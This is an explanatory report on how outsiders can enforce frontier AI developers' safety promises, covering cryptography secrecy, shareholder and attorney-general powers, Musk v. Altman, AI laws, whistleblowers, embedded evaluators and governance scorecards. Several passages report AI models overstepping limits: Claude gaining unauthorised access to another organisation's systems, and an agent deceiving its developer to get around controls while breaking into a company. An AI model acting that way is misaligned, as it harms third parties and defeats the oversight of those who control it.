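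A stock market listing leads to less disclosure when the AI laboratory is part of a larger company. Alphabet and Meta have published accounts for years without showing what their frontier laboratories cost. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but a company can keep its drafts confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Sometimes another company's filing is the better source, as when SpaceX disclosed its computing contract with Anthropic months before Anthropic's own prospectus appeared.

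### The cryptography findings of 2026

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy when they discover something that would help attackers everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this situation in 2026, when their unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps online data private.

Anthropic had published earlier results of this kind. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on some "post-quantum" methods, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack would need far more quantum computing power than exists today.

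Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the details of some cryptography findings secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, but they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

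*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's mixed messages confused even security experts, while cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) blames the lack of detail for rumours that attackers would soon be able to break into banks. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the findings broke or only weakened them.

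Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and one of the founders of modern cryptography, set out a middle position the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to fix them, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but most of her argument does not depend on it.

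The history of cryptography partly supports her. IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics found it independently and published it around 1990. That secret lasted about fifteen years, but this one may last much less time, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months.

The companies cited Goldwasser in their statement, and her argument supports their decision to keep looking for weaknesses. It supports their secrecy only for a time, because the scrutiny she values requires independent experts to see the results eventually.

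The companies have a sound reason to withhold their methods, since an attacker could use them and the defence will take years to install everywhere. They also seem to have followed a consistent rule, publishing when no system in use was at risk. Whether they should have named the affected standards is less clear. Naming them would help a bank with thousands of old systems decide which to replace first, but it would also show a hostile government which standards to attack with its own models. The NSA's advice lets the bank start work without the names, which favours withholding them for now.

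Their refusal to give dates is the least convincing part. Exact dates might reveal how fast the models are improving, but they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. The companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They could give a timeline to an independent reviewer now, or promise to publish one once that work is done.

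VandeHei also reports that the government asked the laboratories to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He adds that the NSA examines unreleased models, and sometimes slows them, more than the public knows. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes having asked for a pause. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging what to publish, because a weakness that stays secret may help it break foreign codes.

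The secrecy soon extended from the findings to the tools. By 8 December Anthropic had barred all customers, including vetted security professionals, from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. It expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged they might also block legitimate work on new codes and some pure mathematics. Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, warns in the protest *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that such limits could cripple independent research and hinder the engineers who have to replace the weakened systems. The percentage is a poor measure of that danger because very few of Claude's users are cryptographers. If the limits remain, the researchers best able to check the companies' claims will have to do so without the models used to produce those claims.

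## Who outside the company can enforce its promises

Outsiders can sue a frontier developer, fine it or publish warnings about it, but few can stop a release. The European Commission comes closest, because it can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. In the United States, most outsiders would first have to persuade a court, and the company may release the model before the court rules.

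| Outside party | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders of a PBC | The benefit report and, for a proper purpose, records such as board minutes | That directors balance profit against other interests | Nothing without a court, and the legal test favours directors |
| Investors misled about safety | Public statements, then internal documents if a lawsuit gets far enough | Compensation for their losses | Nothing |
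| California's and Delaware's attorneys general (for OpenAI) | What they learn in regular meetings and investigations | Compliance with the 2025 agreements | A release or restructuring, if a court agrees |
| States with frontier AI laws | Published safety rules and incident reports | That a company follows its own rules | Usually nothing directly |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Safety measures and fines | Sales of a model in the EU |
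| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, staff and tools, as the company agrees | Whatever their contract allows | Nothing |

### Stockholders and the balancing duty

Only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million of stock if that is less. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% would be about $35 billion and the $2 million minimum applies. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares.

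Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit affordable for a pension fund, or even for a charity worried about AI. OpenAI is still unlisted, so plaintiffs would need to own about $17 billion of its stock, based on its valuation of about $852 billion after the March 2026 funding round.

Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue. Suppose the board in the earlier virus example releases the model at once, and a fund with $2 million of stock objects. To sue on the company's behalf, the fund generally must have owned shares when the board made the decision. It must then overcome the law's protection for informed and disinterested decisions. A director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict over the balancing duty, so even a founder with $20 billion of stock could count as disinterested.

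Members of the public can't sue a company for breaking its mission, because directors owe them no duty. This rule is practical because without it, anyone could challenge any decision by a company whose purpose is to benefit humanity, and one plaintiff might demand a release that another wanted to block. A person injured by a model may still have an ordinary injury claim.

A PBC can invite more scrutiny by writing an outside standard or a regular independent certification into its charter or bylaws. Delaware law allows this but does not require it, so an assessor should check whether the company has done it.

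### Misleading statements about safety

Investors can also sue a company over false statements about safety. The rules for a prospectus are the strictest, but the main US anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements anywhere, including in a blog post or a system card. Under that rule, investors must show that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

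Suppose Anthropic announced that it had never released a model against its safety team's advice, and documents later showed that it had done so twice. If the news cut its share price by 5%, its market value would fall by about $87 billion. Investors who had bought shares at the inflated price could sue for their part of the loss, and their claims could total far more than any fine under a state AI law.

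However, the money would go to investors, not to anyone the model had harmed. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague. Courts usually treat "we take safety seriously" as too general to mislead anyone, and a company that reserves the right to change its safety policy has not lied when it does so. A precise promise with a date is more useful to the public but carries more legal risk for the company, which may be one reason such promises are rare.

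### How the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's concessions

OpenAI's concessions have stronger enforcers because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. If California's or Delaware's attorney general thought OpenAI had broken the 2025 agreements, they could demand records, negotiate a remedy, and then ask a court to order compliance. In a serious case, they could ask the court to remove directors of the Foundation. No attorney general has comparable power over Anthropic's mission, because no charity controls Anthropic.

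An attorney general could most easily bring a case if OpenAI released a model that the Safety and Security Committee had ordered it to hold. The committee's power to halt a release is written down, and the attorney general could seek an emergency order within days. Showing that directors had let profit influence a safety decision would be much harder if the committee had raised no objection. The evidence would be in minutes and private messages, and a director could say that speed served the mission.

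Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face attack raises this harder question, because OpenAI restarted its tests after several warnings. The campaign wants the company's first annual report to state what the committee knew at each stage and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires so little disclosure. The attorneys general can request information that the public can't see, but they are elected officials with many other duties, and their successors may care less about OpenAI.

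California's attorney general has sued over the Hugging Face attack, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. An injunction could matter more than the penalties if it gave a judge continuing authority over how OpenAI tests its models.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to use his position as a donor to enforce OpenAI's mission. He had given about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. His main claims at trial were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had diverted a charity from its purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

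Elon Musk's lawsuit could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had come without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. They called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor, since Musk had started xAI before he sued.

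On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. As Fortune (2026) reported, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

The outcome of the case depended on when a three-year time limit had started to run. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, explains that Musk dated the breach, or at least his discovery of it, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The judge had twice refused to end the case early because the dispute was factual, and she left it to the jury.

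Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and she had said substantial evidence supported the finding in this case.

A donor who watches a charity change gradually may not know which change to sue over until it is too late. An attorney general can act without having donated, and while a restructuring is still being negotiated, as two did in 2025. The trial was still somewhat useful to outsiders because it produced Zico Kolter's testimony about the committee's two formal delays.

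### State and European AI laws

Frontier AI laws turn some of a company's own safety rules into legal duties. The main requirements are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Internal governance | Publish and follow a safety framework, and describe how the company makes sure staff apply it | Publish and follow a safety framework | Adopt a framework and assign responsibility for risk at every level |
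| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

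Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework even if nobody had complained.

The American fines are tiny compared with the sums at stake. In the virus example, waiting costs the developer $600 million, while releasing the model in breach of its own framework risks a $1 million fine in California. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes. At that same rate, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, more than three times the cost of waiting. A company may still fear the publicity of a California case, and a finding that it broke its own rules would help investors who wanted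 to sue.

SB 53 has other gaps. A company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. If an AI agent breaks into another company without hurting anyone, its developer must report the break-in only if the agent deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not require it to report the Hugging Face attack.

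It is also unclear how readily California will use the law. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics accused OpenAI of breaking the state's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation doesn't establish a violation, but if a regulator investigated and published its reasons, other developers would better understand the rules.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if the danger is serious enough, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers cover sales in the EU, so they may never apply to a model that an American company keeps for internal use.

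### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators often learn of a broken promise only when an employee tells them. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to directors at least every quarter.

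SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover contractors or staff in other jobs, although general employment law may. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after a dispute over how he communicated with METR, could not have relied on it for those conversations. An employee with a serious concern is safer going to the attorney general first. In the EU, workers who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

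An assessor can ask a developer how many reports its anonymous channel received in the past year, how many reached the board and what changed afterwards. If a company with thousands of employees received no reports, its staff probably don't trust the channel.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Early that year METR had run a pilot study of AI agents used inside developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, so SpaceXAI was the only one of the five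 frontier developers that did not take part.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also serve as evaluators. Anthropic had already signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's narrower programme followed in November.

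The terms improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

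The evaluator's agreement that the risk is low is much less reassuring than it might sound. A case for safety that rests on models' weaknesses will stop holding, because models are becoming more capable every few months. An assessor who reads that an evaluator "agreed" with a company should always check why.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. It can still require redactions. METR's first high-access study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators write that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing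 information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still tell readers what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

The access led to a disagreement over whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims on the same subject, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Evaluators can evidently change a developer's reports, but it is harder to tell whether they can change its conduct.

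Even preparing for an evaluator can help a company find problems. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its own search had missed. They contained a fourth case in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

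Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to regulate in a small field.

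Suppose an embedded evaluator learns on Monday that the developer in the virus example will release its model on Friday. The evaluator can object to managers and start writing a report, which the company may check for confidential material. If the chief executive releases the model anyway, the public reads the warning after the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues say evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop". A contract could partly fix this by letting the evaluator go directly to the Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust, and by delaying the launch until that body had answered.

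### Slowing down together

A developer that pauses alone may only fall behind its rivals. Embedded evaluators could also help with this problem by confirming that every company was keeping to the same limits, which is why Amodei treated them as the first step towards a slower pace. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported this direction.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

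US law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to delay their products. The subscribers would have to show an actual agreement, and public support for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence of one. But good intentions would not necessarily protect a real agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

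Developers can probably share test methods and warnings about threats at much lower legal risk than they could agree on release dates. But even a failed lawsuit may make company lawyers nervous about harmless conversations. The simplest solution is for a government to impose the limit, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. The law would still not cover foreign competitors. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only so far because they want to stay ahead of China. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other even less, let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 treaty.

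### The case for outside law

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who spent much of his career judging disputes about corporate boards, does not think society should rely on them to make AI safe. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025), he cites tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. Companies profited from selling all four but never paid for all the harm, and many stockholders kept their gains. He compares business to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players start committing fouls to survive.

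His main remedy is liability. At first, a company whose AI harms someone should have to pay even if the victim can't prove carelessness, and the company's ignorance of how its AI works should never excuse it. Courts should also look past subsidiaries with no money until they find an owner that can pay. Once reliable methods exist for showing that an AI system is safe, a company could use such evidence as a defence. The board in the virus example would then have a reason not to release the model early, because the company would have to pay for the consequences, and no regulator would need to judge the model.

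Liability works less well for the worst disasters. A pandemic could cost more than any developer is worth, and compensation would not bring back the dead. Rules for those risks have to apply before the harm occurs, but legislatures are slow. California's law came into force more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. OpenAI, by contrast, released Astra 27 days after its preliminary finding. A developer's board can delay a release on the day it decides to.

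Enforcement can be fast even when lawmaking is slow. The export control order of June 2026 took Fable and Mythos offline within hours because the government already had the power to issue it. A safety regulator with similar power would also need access to models before release, published criteria for stopping a model, and a quick appeal process for the company.

Until such a regulator exists, the states and investors mostly enforce promises that companies wrote themselves. Stronger internal rules therefore give outsiders more to enforce, but a developer that expects strict enforcement has a reason to promise less.

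## How developers' governance is scored and compared

Two detailed scorecards rate Anthropic's governance above OpenAI's, based largely on what the companies have written and published. An assessor who gives more credit for powers that have been used would rank OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee above Anthropic's trust. The ranking depends on the method, and each method overlooks some aspects of governance.

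| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades | Broad differences between companies, including some past conduct | Exact legal powers, and whatever companies keep private |
| Percentage scores for safety frameworks | Missing or vague promises | Whether a company keeps its promises |
| Legal analysis | Who can appoint, remove or overrule whom | Informal pressure, and whether anyone uses a power |
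| Test of stop authority | Whether a claimed power has a record behind it | Private uses of the power, and whether a stop was wise |

### Letter grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

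In "governance and accountability", Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. On the experts' scale, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, and an F means no credible accountability framework.

These grades are mostly about whistleblowing, which three of the area's four indicators cover. Those three assess how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The fourth assesses company structure. The institute scored policy quality out of 10 using 29 features, and Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Because Anthropic and OpenAI have similar scores and both publish their policies, Anthropic's lead of a full grade probably comes from its structure or its treatment of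 people who raised concerns. Readers cannot tell which, because the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential.

The experts received a short description of each company's structure. Anthropic and OpenAI got several paragraphs, while Meta's whole entry reads "For-profit company" and doesn't mention that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes.

The index better reflects conduct that contradicts a policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

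Letter grades can also make a tiny gap look important. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The index's main table lists OpenAI's grade as a C, down from a C+ six months earlier, but the report's text still lists 2.28 as a C+.

### Percentage scores for safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies solely on their published safety rules. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. A commitment worded as "we will" earns a higher score than one worded as "we may consider".

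| Company | Governance score in the framework study | Overall score in the framework study | Governance grade in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% | C− |
| Median of all 12 companies | 20% | 18% | |

Anthropic's governance score shows how the method works:

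1. One criterion asks whether a company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic's policy describes its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail, so it earned 75%. The median company earned nothing.
2. The researchers combined this with their scores for decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. The weighted average was 49%.
3. Governance is a quarter of the total, so it contributed 12.25 points. The other three groups, at 26%, 21% and 41%, contributed 22 points, for a total of about 34%.

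Anthropic owes its narrow first place to governance. Without that group, it would average 29% and OpenAI 33%.

Anthropic's 75% score is for how well it describes its officer's job, so it would have earned the same score if the officer had never objected to anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

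The low percentages are not as bad as they look, because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 75% for governance and 54% overall. The researchers also publish their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them, which is an advantage over the index's confidential grades.

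xAI scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on governance in the framework study but far lower in the index. Both results can be right, since the study covers who, on paper, makes and checks risk decisions, while the index mostly covers whistleblowing. Comparing two "governance scores" therefore requires checking what each one measures.

### What a legal analysis adds

A lawyer examining a developer reads its charter, bylaws and contracts to work out who can appoint or remove people, who can veto decisions, what majorities are required, and who can change those rules. This doesn't produce a single score, but it can uncover facts that would change a developer's score.

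The index's entry on OpenAI, for example, says the Foundation "remains in control" but does not explain how. The legal documents show that control rests on a special class of stock, which the Foundation would keep even if it sold all its ordinary shares. The entry also says the company must consider all its stakeholders' interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission. An expert who relied on the entry would miss one of the strongest points in OpenAI's favour.

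Legal analysis has its own weaknesses. Important contracts are often private, and specialists can read the same clause differently, as they have with the vote needed to remove an OpenAI director. Legal analysis also reveals little about informal power. In early November 2023, a lawyer would have correctly concluded that OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman, but when the board did so later that month, he returned within days.

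### A four-part test of stop authority

Organisations can set up a committee that looks impressive and changes nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their test with this danger in mind. A developer that claims somebody can stop a model must provide four things:

- **A named person** who owns the decision and can explain it afterwards. A committee or job title is not enough.
- **A date** when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
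- **A number** that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop** that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation. An honest statement that neither has happened is also acceptable.

If any of the four is missing, they would publish the response as a non-answer. The table applies the test to OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust, using the public facts about each.

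| Requirement | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Zico Kolter chairs it. Who owned each decision to delay: **unknown** | Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs it. Who would own a decision to intervene over a release: **unknown** |
| Date | Board resolution in September 2024, agreement with California in October 2025. Dates of the delays: **unknown** | Set up in 2023, with the right to elect four directors since February 2026. Date of any intervention over a release: **unknown** |
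| Number | Two formal delays. Total decisions reviewed or changed: **unknown** | Four of seven board seats. Decisions challenged or changed: **unknown** |
| Stop used or tested | Used twice, and OpenAI accepted both requests. Whether it would survive a refusal: **unknown** | Used its power to choose directors. Whether it has ever affected a release: **unknown** |

Neither body passes, because neither has a publicly named person responsible for the decision to stop. The committee comes closer, since its chair has testified to two delays.

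The trust is harder to test because it can act only through the directors it elects. A fairer test is whether it has ever replaced a director over safety, or whether a director it chose has changed a decision about a model. "Unknown" doesn't mean "no" here, since trustees may have persuaded Anthropic privately. Anthropic could fill several of these gaps with one sentence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a company plainly admit that nobody has used a stop yet than describe its procedures.

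They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Frequent stops may come from a vigilant committee or from careless work earlier on. Two delays at OpenAI and none known at Anthropic therefore do not prove that OpenAI is safer.

### How the ranking changes when use counts for more

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose an assessor awards 25 points for each of four features on paper:

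- The body can halt a release directly.
- It can replace the company's directors.
- Its members mostly sit outside the company's board.
- It has no financial interest in the company's value.

The trust scores 75 because it has the last three of the four features, and the committee scores 25 because it has only the first. The assessor then scores use out of 100. The committee gets 50 because it has obtained delays, but never against resistance, and the trust gets 0.

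| Weight given to written powers and to use | Committee | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 75% written, 25% use | 31 | 56 |
| 50% written, 50% use | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% written, 75% use | 44 | 19 |

The committee scores higher than the trust when use counts for more than half of the total. These scores are judgements, and small changes to them affect the comparison. If the trust got 25 points for use because it has chosen several directors, the committee would lead only when use counted for more than two-thirds.

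The right weights depend on what the assessor wants to know. If the chief executive is willing to listen, the committee's record is the better evidence of whether somebody will delay the next risky release. If the chief executive is determined to go ahead, neither body's record helps much, and the assessor has to rely on written powers. Under those powers, the committee could order a halt immediately, while the trust might need weeks to replace a director.

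### Silence, ties and old information

Scorers often treat missing information as bad practice. The Future of Life Institute gave zero for any whistleblowing feature it found no information on. Anthropic got 0 out of 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while OpenAI got 10. Anthropic's average for reporting channels is 8.25 if it has no such channel, but could be as high as 9.5 if it has one that its published policy leaves out. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing only the lower figure.

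Companies can also raise their scores by answering the institute's questionnaire. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google's policy scored almost as well as Anthropic's because the company described it in the questionnaire. Companies also get credit under one indicator for completing the questionnaire. The institute admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this problem because it is presented only as a measure of disclosure.

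Some scorers have ties to the companies or ideas they assess. SaferAI helped to write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 then came third overall in SaferAI's study and second on governance, with 38%. Expert help may simply have made the framework better, but that help came from the organisation that later scored it. SaferAI also supplied indicators and evidence for the index's grades on safety frameworks, so agreement between the two scorecards in that area is weaker confirmation than it seems. The four-part test has four authors, three of whom work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

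The institute chose its experts partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, but it has policy views of its own. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe, though a company could reject that policy and still be well governed.

Old information is the easiest error to check. For its July 2026 entry on Anthropic's trust, the institute reused its text from summer 2025. By the time Anthropic listed in November, much had changed:

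| What the index's entry says | Position at the November 2026 listing |
|---|---|
| The trust will gain the right to choose a majority of the board in stages | It has had that right since February 2026 |
| The trust has five members | Four, with one vacancy, when Anthropic last announced a new trustee in October |
| The trust can select and remove its directors | Employees can overrule it on one of its four seats |
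| Growing supermajorities of stockholders can change the arrangement | Ending the trust takes 85% of ordinary shareholders |
| Nothing about a special share for the founders | The founders' share in effect decides the other three seats |

Only the first line was clearly out of date when the institute collected its evidence. The others reflect later events or terms that Anthropic had not yet made public. In June the trust had more power than the entry described, but by December it had less control over one of its seats.

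The other entries are also out of date. OpenAI's entry includes a 2025 recap that still describes the cap on investors' returns in the present tense, although OpenAI removed the cap that October. The index's evidence also ends before the Hugging Face attack and the dismissal of three safety researchers, so OpenAI's C grade reflects neither. The framework study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anyone quoting a grade should give the date of its evidence, and any assessment of who controls Anthropic needs evidence from its October 2026 filing or later.
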